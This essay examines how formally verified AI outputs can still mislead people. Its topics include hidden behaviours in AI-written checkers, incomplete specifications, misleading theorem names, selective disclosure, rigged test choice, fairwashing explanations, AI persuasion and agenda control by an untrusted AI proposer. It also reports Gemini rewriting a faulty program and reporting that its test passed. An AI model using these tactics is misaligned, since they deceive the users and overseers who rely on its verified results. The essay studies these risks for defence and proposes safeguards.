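On 11 September 2026, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, published the declaration "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics". They did not dispute that AI can solve major problems. *25 Fields-Medaillen gegen das Benchmark-Rennen* (Cornelißen, 2026) quotes their argument that a solution is only a means to the real aim, "conceptual understanding and insight", and a rough sign of progress towards it. In the past, solving a famous problem usually involved finding a new method. The medallists fear that a very large number of bare true-or-false verdicts could leave less room for new ideas.

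Timothy Gowers, a Fields medallist who did not sign the declaration, agrees that people learn a lot from problems they fail to solve. In *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter*, Gowers (2026) recalls trying and failing to prove Fermat's Last Theorem at about 11. Along the way, he discovered that if you list the cubes 1, 8, 27, 64, 125 and keep taking differences between neighbours, you eventually get 6 every time. But he objects that the declaration treats one attitude as the right one, when some mathematicians solve problems in order to understand and others seek understanding in order to solve problems.

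Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind gives a stronger reply in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026). Nguyen points out that mathematicians routinely use theorems they have not fully understood. For example, the proof of the classification of finite simple groups runs to thousands of pages, more than any one person can understand. Mathematicians who build on a machine-checked proof that nobody understands are continuing this practice, and the checker at least removes the risk of a mistake in the reasoning.

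Nguyen is right about theorems that people use as tools. The medallists are worried about where new methods will come from, and there is little evidence about that. The refutation of ETH is mildly encouraging, since experts learned a new method from an AI proof within days. But they already knew the field well from years of working on problems. Sanderson (2026), in *If math is more than proof*, proposes giving "motivated explanations" the kind of academic credit that mathematicians have traditionally earned for new proofs.

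### Software that no person has read

Unlike a proof, a program runs on somebody's computer, even if nobody has read it. The AI-built checkers that Philipp described in November 2026 show how far people can already trust such a program. They check certificates from solvers, which security analysts use, for example, to establish that a network has no attack path. AI agents, mostly running Claude Opus 5.5, wrote about 45,000 lines for the proof assistant Isabelle and 87,000 lines of verified Rust code. A person decided what to build and reviewed about 5,000 lines of specifications, but nobody reviewed the code or the proofs.

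For most types of certificate, separate agents wrote two checkers, a slow one in Isabelle and a fast one in Rust. The program verifier Verus checked the fast ones. Since Verus relies on a solver, Philipp ran the new checkers on the solver's answers. They certified all 3,726 answers Verus needed for 20 pieces of software, including the three fast checkers. Both versions of another checker accepted 15,662 proofs from a different solver. Testing against the new checkers and other tools exposed serious errors in three existing proof checkers and five solvers.

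Philipp publishes a list of everything the user still has to trust. It includes the core of Isabelle, several compilers, the part of Verus that translates programs into logic, the specifications, and the tools that enforce the project's rules. It also includes the code that reads input files and prints verdicts. The agents wrote that code as well. Other programs tested much of it, but no person read it.

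Philipp planted faults in the project's files to test its safeguards. The verified checkers rejected every false certificate. The ordinary tools that enforced the rules had six gaps, which Philipp then fixed. The test could cover only faults that somebody had thought of.

### Who would notice an extra behaviour?

The main theorem about each checker guarantees that if the checker accepts a certificate, the solver's answer is correct, but it doesn't limit what else the checker does. Philipp points out that a checker could satisfy the theorem and still secretly copy its input elsewhere, or reject valid certificates under some hidden condition. Philipp did not build either, but none of the project's automatic safeguards check for such behaviour.

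An experiment gives some idea of how much the proofs leave open. Philipp made 492 small changes to the verified code and ran the verifier on each changed program. It rejected 396. Of the 96 that passed, 32 differed from the original only in rejecting more than they should.

Users would soon notice a checker that often rejected good certificates, but probably not one that did so once in a million checks. Comparing verdicts would never reveal a checker that also copied its input, because all its verdicts would be right. Somebody would have to monitor the computer or read the code to detect the copying.

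That reader could be another AI. In one part of the project, AI reviewers found faults in four of six rounds, though the project's own validation tool had reported complete success each time. But nearly all the agents ran the same model, and Philipp warns that running them separately does not make their errors independent. If that model were hostile, it would also be a poor reviewer of its own work.

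### Reading only the specification

Philipp concludes that people should concentrate on the specifications. This division of labour is realistic because people would read 5,000 lines instead of 132,000, but they would have to notice what the specifications leave out.

*Trust the Spec, Not the Code* (Farchi, 2026) describes an AI-generated online banking program that transfers money between accounts. Farchi deliberately didn't read the code, and instead proved that the specified transfers never change the total amount of money. When the AI rewrote the specification in a formal notation, it left out the rule that the sender must own the account the money comes from. A program could have taken money from a stranger's account and still met the specification. The proof could not reveal the omission, because theft doesn't change the total either. Farchi found it by reviewing the specification.

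Another gap is that Farchi's transfer rule does not require the two accounts to be different. If a customer with 100 in an account transfers 30 from that account to itself, the rule gives it two new balances, 70 and 130. A program that stored 130 would create money. Farchi's program compares the totals before and after each transfer, which would catch the error, but only if somebody made such a transfer.

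Even widely used specifications contain mistakes. Philipp's reviews found a misplaced parenthesis in the published standard for solver input, and another passage that, read literally, conflicts with a leading solver's behavior on 12,867 inputs.

A reader who suspects a particular extra behaviour can add a requirement, such as noninterference for secrets, that rules it out. Philipp suggests a completeness theorem, which would prove that a checker accepts all valid certificates.

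### Does a readable solution restore the check?

The alternative is to make the output easier to understand. For formal proofs this is fairly safe, because an untrusted AI can shorten a proof and the checker can test the new version. But the checker can't test explanations in English. Fortnow suggests asking an AI for help with a difficult step, and finds that Claude writes up proofs better than OpenAI's model. Such help is useful to readers who can judge the answer, but a fluent explanation may be misleading.

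In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (2024), Jan Hendrik Kirchner, Yining Chen and colleagues at OpenAI tried to make models' solutions to school arithmetic problems easier to check. They had found that rewarding a model only for correct answers could make its solutions harder to follow. So they trained a small model, the verifier, to judge whether a solution was correct. They rewarded a "helpful" model for correct solutions that convinced the verifier and a "sneaky" model for wrong solutions that convinced it.

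During training, the small verifier became harder to fool. People checking solutions under time pressure became more accurate on the helpful model's correct solutions but less accurate on the sneaky model's wrong ones, because both models were being trained to be convincing.

A reader's approval is evidence that a solution is good only if the reader approves good solutions more often than bad ones. Suppose a reader approves 80% of good solutions and 40% of bad ones, so that approval is twice as likely for a good one. If clearer writing raises these figures to 90% and 60%, the reader rejects fewer good solutions, but approval is now only one and a half times as likely for a good one. The approval is therefore weaker evidence, even though the reader feels more confident.

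Later research has mostly measured good solutions. For example, Yu and colleagues rewarded reasoning that another model could follow, which made the reasoning more useful without reducing accuracy. That result does not measure how often a reader would accept a deliberately deceptive solution. Measuring this requires giving readers flawed solutions that a capable model has made as convincing as it can.

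A reader can avoid relying on that impression by rebuilding the result, as O'Donnell and Kintali did. A programmer who understands how a program works can write a new version, prove that it meets the same specification, and discard the original along with anything hidden in it. For a program of 87,000 lines, this would take so much work that there would be little point in having the AI write it first.

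## How can a true result mislead through what is said about it?

A verified result usually comes with words that no verifier has checked. A theorem has a name, a program has comments, and the generator may add a summary or a reason to act. People who can't follow the proof or rebuild the program have to rely on these words. For example, this is a true theorem in Lean:

`theorem never_overdrawn (balance withdrawal : ℕ) : balance - withdrawal ≥ 0`

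A bank manager might conclude from the theorem's name that no customer can overdraw an account. But ℕ means the natural numbers, and in Lean the subtraction of natural numbers never goes below 0, so 2 − 3 = 0. The theorem holds for any two natural numbers, even if the bank lets customers withdraw whatever they like. The kernel would also accept it under the name `lemma_7`.

*Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) examines five collections of Lean problems used to test AI systems and finds formal statements that omit part of the original problem, along with many other hazards. One problem asks for a proof of an inequality and for the cases where the two sides are equal. The Lean version contains only the inequality, so anyone who sees the original problem beside an accepted proof will think the AI did more than it did. Automatic checks raised 4,833 warnings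 across about 10,000 problems. In 398 cases, they also produced machine-checked evidence of a fault, such as contradictory assumptions, from which anything can be proved. The collections overlap, so these counts do not give an error rate.

### Which problem did the AI solve?

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. One of the million-dollar Millennium Prize problems is to determine whether a smooth flow can "blow up", meaning that its speed becomes infinite somewhere. In September 2026, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* announced a solution with a Lean proof. Its opening paragraph says that the equations "can develop a singularity in finite time" but does not mention that the proof relies on an external force acting on the fluid.

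The official 2000 wording of the problem allows such a force. *Formal Conjectures* (2026), which describes a collection of 7,559 Lean statements started at Google DeepMind, reports that OpenAI proved a statement already in the collection, changing only details such as notation. So the proof settles the official problem, and nobody tampered with the statement.

But most experts usually think of a different problem, the equations without the force, Howlett reports in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?* The mathematician Luis Silvestre told Howlett, "The most important problem is unsolved." On 17 September three other mathematicians posted a proof that OpenAI's method cannot work without a highly contrived force. Diego Córdoba, who helped develop the approach behind the result, defends including a force because every real fluid is subject to one. Both sides can accept the theorem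 and still disagree about whether "a solution to Navier–Stokes" describes it fairly.

A similar gap appeared in November 2025, when Aristotle, an AI system from the company Harmonic, proved a Lean statement of a problem posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. In *Erdos 124 AI Solution*, an online discussion that Nguyễn (2025) started, Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that collects Erdős's problems, confirmed that the proof was correct. But Erdős had posed two versions of the problem, and Aristotle had solved the easier one. In January 2026, Aristotle proved one version of another Erdős problem, but it was unclear whether that was the version Erdős intended. According to *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026), a second run proved a clarified version two days later.

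Careful labelling can keep readers from mistaking a weaker result for a stronger one. A package on Reservoir, a directory of Lean software, disproves Erdős's conjecture about how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Its theorem is named `erdos_unit_distance_uniform_constant_false`, and a Lean challenge with the similar name `erdos_unit_distance_conjecture_false` requires a stronger result. The summary "disproves the unit-distance conjecture" would fit both, but the package's description states that its theorem is the weaker one.

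A verifier also can't confirm that a result is new. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) describes a project that used AI to work through 700 Erdős problems listed as open. The project settled 13, but eight of these already had solutions in the literature.

### Fixed statements and plain labels

One remedy is to use comparator with a statement fixed in advance, so that the generator supplies only the proof. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, does this in a benchmark of 68 conjectures. It took 50 of the statements from Formal Conjectures, and Bloom reviewed the rest. The AI may submit a proof of a conjecture or of its negation. The result can then go into a fixed template as proved, disproved or unresolved.

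The template also guards against reports about the wrong object. *Interactive theorem proving is not adversarially robust* gives a first-hand example in which an early version of Google's Gemini was given a deliberately faulty sorting program and asked to write a test. Gemini rewrote the program correctly, ran the test on the new version and reported that it had passed. A tool that always ran the test on the user's own file would have reported a failure.

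People still make mistakes in fixed statements. An audit of 100 statements from *Formal Conjectures* found at least 14 that did not match their sources, though only three of these were weaker than intended. A commenter on *Interactive theorem proving is not adversarially robust* writes the main statements with as little AI help as possible, so that any errors are "(hopefully random) mistakes" and not manipulation. But if the generator can choose which statements to prove, it can look for the weak ones. If 3% of the 1,642 open problems in *Formal Conjectures* were too weak, there would be about 49 to find. People therefore inspect the statement again whenever someone reports a proof of an open problem.

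A template leaves no room for findings nobody asked for. A generator that failed to prove a conjecture but discovered a useful new method would have to report "unresolved" and leave out the method.

Names and comments in a program need a different remedy, because people have to maintain the code. A tool can delete the comments and replace the names with neutral ones, such as `f1` and `x2`, without changing what the program does. But this would remove helpful labels along with any misleading ones, making a long program even harder to read. A separate AI could then write new names and comments from the stripped code. Without the first AI's reasons for its choices, it might describe what each part does but miss the purpose. If it were a copy of the first AI, it might also share that AI's mistakes or aims, as with AI reviewers.

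### What silence reveals

A generator that outputs only true statements can still choose which ones to include. In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each showed that a listener can sometimes defeat this selection by assuming that whatever the speaker leaves out is unfavorable.

Suppose a program has a security score from 0 to 4, with each score equally likely. The generator has access to the score and acts to make the user's estimate of it as high as possible. It can say nothing, or supply a proof that the score is at least some number. If the user read silence as an average score of 2, a generator with a 3 or 4 would supply a proof. Silence would then mean 0, 1 or 2, which averages 1, so a generator with a 2 would also do better to prove it. That leaves 0 and 1, and a generator with a 1 would do better to prove it too, so silence means 0. By the same reasoning, "at least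 3" means exactly 3, because a generator with a 4 would have proved that instead.

*Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1986) extended this reasoning to several speakers with different interests. In the simplest version, a sceptical listener assumes the worst consistent with what a speaker has proved. This gets the speaker to reveal everything only if the listener can check the claims, knows which facts the speaker has, and knows what the speaker wants the listener to believe. Proving a fact must also be little or no burden to the speaker.

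A verifier takes care of the first condition. The second is much harder to meet with an AI. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the generator never worked out the security score, in which case it has to stay silent. Silence is now ambiguous, and a generator with a 0 or 1 can hide among those that don't know. Ignorant generators account for half of all cases, and their programs average 2. Generators hiding a 0 or 1 account for another fifth, and their programs average 0.5. So the average score of a program that comes with no proof is

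(0.5 × 2 + 0.2 × 0.5) / 0.7 ≈ 1.57.

A user who reasons perfectly will therefore value a program that scores 0 as if it scored 1.57. A generator whose program scores 2 or more still gains by proving the score, so only the lowest scores stay hidden.

In practice, the user would not know the 50% figure either, or even have a list of facts that the AI might know. The AI may have noticed a kind of weakness that nobody has named. A user who assumed the worst about everything the AI left unsaid would have to reject every program. The third condition also fails if the user doesn't know the AI's aims, because the user then can't tell which facts the AI would want to hide.

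### Would an opposing advocate help?

A second AI could look for damaging facts that the first left out. In the example, suppose the second AI wants the score to look low and has a 50% chance of knowing it, independently of the first. Whenever it knows that a score is 0 or 1, it will prove it, so it will expose half of the low scores that the first AI hides. If the two always knew the same facts, one or the other would have a reason to reveal any score above or below the average. Two copies of one model may well know the same facts, but they may also share an aim and so not act as opponents.

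Milgrom and Roberts found that competition between speakers is not generally enough to protect an unsophisticated or poorly informed listener, although it can help if the speakers' interests are sufficiently opposed. Kartik, Lee and Suen (2019), in *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games*, show that when disclosing checkable facts takes effort or money, adding speakers can leave the listener worse informed, because each speaker may disclose less if another might do so. Searching for a long proof may take an AI considerable computation. The user also has to pay for the second AI and weigh up the two cases.

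### An honest investigation designed to convict

A speaker can also mislead without hiding anything, by choosing what to investigate. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) gives the example of a prosecutor who wants as many convictions as possible. The judge knows that 30% of defendants are guilty and convicts if guilt is at least 50% likely. The prosecutor decides which tests to run and which witnesses to call, but must report the full result honestly.

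With no investigation, the judge acquits everyone, and with a perfect one, the judge convicts 30%. The prosecutor does best with an investigation that always points to guilt when the defendant is guilty but also does so for three innocent defendants in seven. For 100 defendants, the results are:

| Defendants | Result points to guilt | Result points to innocence |
|---|---|---|
| 30 guilty | 30 | 0 |
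| 70 innocent | 30 | 40 |

When the result points to guilt, the chance that the defendant is guilty is 30 in 60, just enough to convict. The judge therefore convicts 60% of defendants, despite knowing that only 30% are guilty, exactly how the investigation works, and why the prosecutor chose it. The investigation leads to 30 wrong verdicts in 100, the same number as acquitting everyone, so the judge gains nothing from it.

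Scepticism about silence doesn't help here, because the prosecutor reports everything. The same could happen if an AI chose how to test its own programs. Suppose 30% of them are safe and the user installs any program that is at least 50% likely to be safe. The AI could choose a test that passes every safe program and three in seven unsafe ones. Every report of a pass would be true, but the user would install 60% of the programs, and half of those would be unsafe.

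The prosecutor's influence is limited because the judge's estimates must still average 30% over all possible results. The judge can therefore reach 50% in at most 0.3 / 0.5 = 60% of cases. If the user of the AI's programs could commit to a 90% threshold, the AI could get at most 0.3 / 0.9, or about 33%, of them accepted, and only about three programs in 100 would be both unsafe and installed. But when the only evidence available is weak, a user with such a strict threshold will reject many safe programs.

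The user could instead choose the tests before the AI writes the program. This is another fixed template, and its drawback is that the AI may know better than the user which parts of the program are likely to fail.

### Explanations that make an unfair system look fair

Choosing a favourable explanation can mislead in a similar way. Suppose a bank prefers applicants from one demographic group, and a rejected applicant would have got the loan either with double the income or as a member of that group. *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI* (2023) points out that the bank could mention only the income when the applicant asks why they were rejected.

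Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues automated this selection in *Fairwashing* (2019). They imagined a company whose decision system is unfair and too complex for outsiders to understand. The company gives an auditor a simple list of if-then rules that supposedly explains the system. They measured unfairness as the gap between two groups' rates of favourable decisions, and fidelity as the share of cases where the rules and the system agree.

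Their program, LaundryML, searches for rule lists with high fidelity, a small gap and few rules. They tried it on two well-known datasets, one on incomes from the 1994 US census and one on reoffending in Florida. For each dataset, they generated 50 rule lists at each of 12 settings. They kept those that at least halved the gap and picked the one with the highest fidelity.

| Dataset | Gap in the real system | Gap in the chosen rules | Fidelity |
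|---|---|---|---|
| Income (men and women) | 13 percentage points | 5.8 points | 90.8% |
| Reoffending (by race) | 17 points | 8.0 points | 74.8% |

In the income example, the company can truthfully say that its rules match more than 90% of the system's decisions. The remaining 9% is more than enough to hide unfairness. In a group of 500 men and 500 women, rules that wrongly gave 36 more women a favourable decision would narrow the gap between men and women by 7.2 percentage points while misdescribing only 3.6% of decisions. The reoffending rules are less convincing because they get one decision in four wrong, and an alert auditor might reject them.

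Single decisions were even easier to explain. Aïvodji and colleagues considered 2,634 women whom the income system had rejected and whose cases showed a gap between men and women in the system's decisions about similar people. For every one of these women, LaundryML found rules that led to the same rejection but showed no gap among similar people. Many rules are consistent with one decision, so a company that only has to give an explanation that fits the decision can choose from a very wide range of explanations.

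In preliminary tests, the rules were slightly less faithful for people outside the group they were meant to convince, which might have offered a way to detect fairwashing. But in *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing*, Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues (2021) found that such explanations can also rationalise later decisions and transfer from one decision system to another, and concluded that fairwashing will be hard to detect. They suggest computing the range of unfairness among all explanations with high fidelity, so that an auditor can see how much freedom the company had.

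An auditor with access to the decisions can avoid the problem by measuring the gap directly. That requires data on each person's sex or race, which a company may not have or may not want to share. The measurement also doesn't show rejected applicants what they could change.

### How persuasive is AI commentary?

The generator may also argue that the user should act on a result. Researchers have measured how well AI systems persuade people, mostly about politics. The largest of these studies, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), involved 76,977 adults in the UK, 19 models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with an opinion from 0 to 100 before and after talking to an AI that tried to change their minds.

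The most persuasive standard model, a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o from March 2025, moved opinions by about 12 points compared with a control group. In one experiment, between 36% and 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained a month later. Tailoring the arguments to the person added less than half a point on average. Telling the model to supply facts and evidence moved opinions by an average of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a basic instruction to be persuasive.

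In one of the methods, a model wrote at least 12 possible replies at each turn, and a second model picked the one it predicted would change the person's mind most. This added about 2.3 points for two open models, Llama 3.1 8B and 405B, and brought the smaller one roughly level with a much larger commercial model. For commercial models the gain averaged only 0.6 points, possibly because their replies varied less. A generator could select its commentary on a verified result in the same way.

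The researchers also checked 466,769 factual claims from the conversations for accuracy. The methods that made the models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate. A fact-checker would therefore remove some of the material, but the study does not show how persuasive the models would have been with only true claims.

Two studies help show when AI persuasion works. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), chatbot conversations had an average effect of 0.203 points on the researchers' scale, compared with 0.135 for short videos of human advocates. Part of the difference may come from comparing a conversation with a video. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) tested a chatbot that secretly tried to influence people's views on universal basic income over eight weeks. Its effect was about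 a tenth that of one open conversation on the subject, which moved 1,406 people by an average of 0.49 points on a five-point scale.

None of these experiments tested verified outputs. Participants gave opinions on political questions rather than deciding whether to install a program or rely on a theorem. An engineer with a technical question might be harder to persuade than a member of the public talking about politics, or might trust the AI more because its proof had just passed. If the results do carry over, asking the generator directly whether to use its work is riskier than reading the remarks it slips into unrelated tasks.

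A user can avoid that risk by discarding the commentary unread and looking only at the statement and the verifier's verdict. A mathematician who wrote the statement loses little except the explanation of the proof. Someone choosing a program loses more, because the commentary may be the only way to learn that the program will run out of memory on large files or needs a particular setting to work safely. Such a warning can be true and useful even if no one can prove it, but a filter that removes every unverified sentence will remove it too.

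## What power does a proposer have over people who can only accept or reject?

A user who discards the commentary must still decide whether to accept the result. When the AI chooses the proposal and the user can only accept or reject it, the AI may largely achieve its goals, even if every proposal is correct and the user fully understands it. Political scientists call this influence agenda control and have studied it since the 1970s, mostly in votes on budgets and laws.

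*Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (Romer and Rosenthal, 1978) models local referendums in which officials put a single budget to the voters. If the voters reject it, spending goes to a fallback level set by law (the status quo), such as last year's budget or zero. The officials want to spend as much as possible, and nobody else can make a proposal. This is now called the setter model because the officials set the agenda.

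Suppose a voter would ideally spend 5 million on the town's schools and dislikes overspending as much as underspending. The school board wants 10 million, but if the voter rejects its proposal, the budget will be 2 million. Since 2 million is 3 million from the voter's ideal, the voter will accept anything from 2 to 8 million, so the board proposes 8. The model assumes that an indifferent voter says yes. With many voters, the board looks for the largest budget that at least half of them will accept.

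| Fallback (millions) | Most the voter will accept | Result | Distance from the voter's ideal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 5 |
| 2 | 8 | 8 | 3 |
| 4 | 6 | 6 | 1 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| 7 | 7 | 7 | 2 |

The board gains nothing from controlling the agenda when the fallback is 5. If the fallback is lower, the voter ends up exactly as far from their ideal as if the board had proposed nothing. A veto protects the voter from outcomes worse than the fallback but from little else, so the proposer can gain more when the fallback is worse.

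Romer and Rosenthal point out that voters can therefore be better off if the board may spend some money without asking them. If it could spend 4 million this way, the fallback would rise from 2 million to 4 million, and the voter would get a budget of 6 million instead of 8 million. Similarly, a highway department can win approval for a more expensive bridge if the old one is falling down, although the best size for a new bridge doesn't depend on the state of the old one.

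### School budgets in Oregon

Oregon offered a good test, because state law set each school district's fallback budget by a formula that started from its spending in 1916. *If at First You Don't Succeed* (Ladha, Romer and Rosenthal, 1982) analysed votes in 111 districts in 1971. In many districts the fallback was too low to run the schools, and in some, schools had closed for several months after voters refused a budget.

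The researchers estimated that schools could not stay open on less than about $211 per pupil. Districts with a fallback just below that level proposed budgets 14.3% higher than districts just above it, as the model predicts if the threat of closure gives the board more power. Above the threshold, a 10% higher fallback was associated with a proposal about 1.8% higher, although the simplest version of the model predicts a lower one. Uncertainty about who will vote makes that prediction less clear, but the evidence is stronger for an effect from the threat of closure than for a smooth relationship between the fallback and the proposed budget.

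Voters also behaved as if they didn't know about state aid, which averaged $229 per pupil. Boards could spend the aid on top of what voters thought they were approving, and this raised proposals by roughly 30%. Voters who overlooked the aid also thought the fallback was worse than it was.

Rejecting a budget brought little improvement. Voters in 42 districts rejected the first proposal. For the next vote, 16 of those districts proposed the same budget, three proposed a slightly higher one, and only ten cut it by more than 2%. All 42 passed a budget within three further votes. Ladha and colleagues suggest that, as closure came nearer, supporters became more likely to vote and some opponents changed their minds.

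Between 1987 and 1990, Oregon guaranteed each district at least the previous year's spending. Corcoran, Romer and Rosenthal, in *The twilight of the setter?*, found that this "safety net" sharply limited the boards' ability to threaten voters with a bad fallback. In a study of 544 New York districts, Romer, Rosenthal and Munley found that large districts behaved more like the budget maximisers the model assumes, while proposals in small ones were closer to what the median voter wanted.

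### Amendments and rival proposals

If the voter could amend the proposal, the board's power would disappear, because the voter would change 8 to 5. Yet legislatures often give up the right to amend their committees' bills. Gilligan and Krehbiel (1987), in *Collective Decision-Making and Standing Committees*, explain why this can make sense. A committee that expects others to rewrite its bill has less reason to study the subject, and may write the bill so that others can't infer exactly what it knows. If the others can only accept or reject the bill, the committee has more influence and so more reason to study the subject. The whole legislature gains from this rule as long as the committee's aims are not too different from its own and studying the subject does not take too much effort.

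The argument for giving up the right to amend is weak here because a user can't assume that an untrusted AI has aims similar to their own. But being allowed to amend a long program helps little if nobody understands the program well enough to change it.

How much a second proposer helps the voter depends on what that proposer wants. Suppose the voter, whose ideal is 5 and fallback is 2, can choose between two offers. If the second proposer wants 0, it can beat the board's offer of 8 by offering 3. The board can then beat 3 with 6, and the bidding ends at 5. If the second proposer wants 7, it offers 7 and the voter accepts. If it wants 10, as the board does, neither has a reason to offer less than 8. The same may be true of two copies of one AI.

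A voter who sees only the offer of 8 may not realise that 5 was feasible. In the basic model this makes no difference, since nobody will offer 5. It matters once the voter can amend the proposal or ask someone else, because a voter who thinks 8 is the best available has no reason to do either.

Voters may also misjudge the proposal itself. Lupia (1992) modelled referendums in which voters know more about the fallback than about the proposal and are unsure what the proposer wants. In the model, credible endorsements can help voters who don't have time to study the proposal. A verifier's verdict is such an endorsement, but it can't help the voter choose between 5 and 8 if both pass.

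A proposer who also controls the evidence can do even better. Kim, Kim and Van Weelden (2023) show in *Persuasion in Veto Bargaining* that being able to persuade the voter strictly benefits the proposer when their interests are likely to differ enough. The proposer then does best by revealing part of the truth, and a test with only two possible results is enough, as it was for the prosecutor who wanted convictions.

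### When the proposer doesn't know what you will accept

A proposer who doesn't know the voter's limit risks asking for too much. Suppose the fallback is 0, the proposer wants 10, and the voter's ideal is either 4 or 7, but only the voter knows which. A voter with an ideal of 4 will accept anything up to 8, while one with an ideal of 7 would accept even 10 over the fallback.

Either voter will accept an offer of 8. The proposer might try 10 first and come down to 8 after a refusal, but a patient voter with an ideal of 7 would expect this and wait for the 8. *Sequential Veto Bargaining with Incomplete Information* (Ali, Kartik and Kleiner, 2022) shows that such waiting can remove most of the proposer's power.

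They also found a strategy that can restore it, which they call leapfrogging. The proposer starts with an offer just under 4. A voter with an ideal of 4 accepts, but a voter with an ideal of 7 would slightly prefer 10 and refuses. After a refusal, the proposer knows the voter's ideal is 7 and can offer 10 and stick to it. If there is an 80% chance that the ideal is 7, the average result is about 0.2 × 4 + 0.8 × 10 = 8.8, which the proposer prefers to a certain 8. In this example, the proposer does better by leapfrogging whenever that chance is above two-thirds.

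A user who keeps rejecting an AI's proposals may get better ones, but with each refusal the AI also learns something about what the user wants. The user could put the request to a fresh copy that doesn't know about the earlier refusals, but that copy has no reason to make a better offer than the previous copy did.

The proposer could get the same result in one step by offering a menu of 4 and 10. In *Delegation in Veto Bargaining*, Kartik, Kleiner and Van Weelden (2020) worked out which menu is best for a proposer who is unsure of the other side's ideal. If ideals become less likely the further they are from the fallback, the best menu can include everything between the fallback and the proposer's own ideal. A voter whose ideal is 4 or 7 then gets exactly that.

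The proposer offers this much choice only because the other side might refuse. When the other side is more likely to share the proposer's preferences, the proposer's best menu gets smaller, and under some conditions it contains only the option the proposer likes most. An AI that has worked for the same user for months may know the user's limits well enough to propose the option it likes most among those the user would accept. Users therefore have some reason to keep their preferences private, although an honest AI would need to know them to do a good job.

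### Leading a committee in a circle

A proposer who faces several voters with different preferences can sometimes get an outcome that is worse for all of them than the fallback. *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature* (Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with three voters and four policies, A, B, C and D, where A is the fallback.

| | Best | Second | Third | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
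| Voter 1 | A | D | C | B |
| Voter 2 | C | B | A | D |
| Voter 3 | B | A | D | C |

The proposer, who wants D, first puts B against A, and B wins with votes from voters 2 and 3. C then beats B with votes from 1 and 2, and D beats C with votes from 1 and 3. Three majority votes have moved the committee from A to D, even though every member prefers A to D.

McKelvey proved in *Intransitivities in multidimensional voting models and some implications for agenda control* (1976) that such paths are normal when options differ in two or more respects, such as cost and speed. Unless some option can't lose to any other, which is rare, a proposer can lead the committee from almost any starting point to almost any other. *Agenda manipulation*, a post on the forum LessWrong, explains the intuition. If the options are points on a map, each member draws a circle around their ideal that passes through the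 current option, and prefers any point inside it. Any point where the circles of a majority overlap would win a vote against the current option. Some of these points lie further out than the current option, and the proposer can repeat the process from there.

The result needs several voters who disagree. A single voter with a consistent ranking accepts only improvements, and so does a group with identical preferences. Voter 2 alone would go from A to B to C and stop, and voter 1 alone would never leave A. Even voters who disagree can be safe if the options lie on a single line, as with the school budget, and each voter likes options less the further they are from that voter's ideal. The median voter's ideal then beats every alternative.

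Foresight may not protect the committee either. Suppose there are three rounds and the proposer ranks the policies D, C, B, A. In each round, it proposes its favourite among the policies that would beat the current one. If the voters reject B in the first round, two rounds remain, and the same strategy will take them from A to B to C. They are therefore choosing in the first round between ending at D and ending at C. Voters 1 and 3 prefer D, so B passes. Ali and colleagues prove that, given enough rounds, a proposer who can adapt each proposal to the previous vote always gets its favourite policy if, for every other policy, there is an alternative that both the proposer and a majority prefer. This result depends on a deadline. Earlier research found that endless opportunities to reconsider severely limit the proposer's power.

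In practice, agenda control is harder than the theorem suggests. *Limits on Agenda Control in Spatial Voting Games* (Feld, Grofman and Miller, 1989) points out that the proposer must know everyone's preferences, and that voters must be willing to switch for a tiny improvement. Moving a committee away from the centre of its members' views may also take an impractically long series of votes. British and American parliamentary practice limits the proposer further, because the fallback normally enters the voting last and the winner has to beat it. In the example, D would lose to A by three votes to none. Only B can beat A, so B is the most the proposer could get.

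A single user who compares options on several criteria can be led in the same circle. Suppose the rows of the table are speed, memory use and ease of maintenance instead of voters, and A to D are versions of a program. A company replaces its current version whenever a new one passes the verifier and is better on at least two of the three criteria. If the AI submits B, C and D in turn, the company ends up with a program worse than the original on all three. An AI can produce a long series of versions far more easily than a politician can arrange a long series of votes. The company can protect itself by comparing each new version with the original as well as with the current one.

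### Choosing from verified options

Verification limits what the AI can propose, but the AI still chooses which passing options to offer and in what order. Suppose a company's software keeps customer records for 2 months. The company's ideal is 5 months, and it considers a month too long as bad as a month too short. It asks an AI for a new program and requires a proof that the program stores and retrieves records correctly. A program can pass with any storage period. If the AI wants the records kept for 10 months, it can offer a program that keeps them for 8, and the company will accept because 8 months is no worse for it than the current 2.

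If the company adds a limit of 9 months to the specification, the AI still proposes 8, but a limit of 7 lowers the proposal to 7. The extra requirement helps only if it excludes what the AI would otherwise have proposed. A better fallback can be just as effective. If the company already had a program that kept records for 4 months, the company would refuse anything above 6. Keeping an old system working, or keeping engineers who can improve it, therefore limits what the AI can get the company to accept. If the company gives up both, its fallback gets worse and the AI's power grows.

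The AI could also offer three verified programs that keep records for 8, 9 and 10 months. The company would choose the 8-month program, as it would have done without the other two. The company benefits from a menu only if it can influence what the menu contains. For example, it could ask for ten programs, one for each retention period from 1 to 10 months, and take the 5-month one. The AI might still fail to supply that program, and if the company hadn't thought to ask for programs that use different outside services, all ten might depend on the same one. The AI would have even more influence if it could also suggest the tasks, as the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky has argued about letting an AI suggest theorems.

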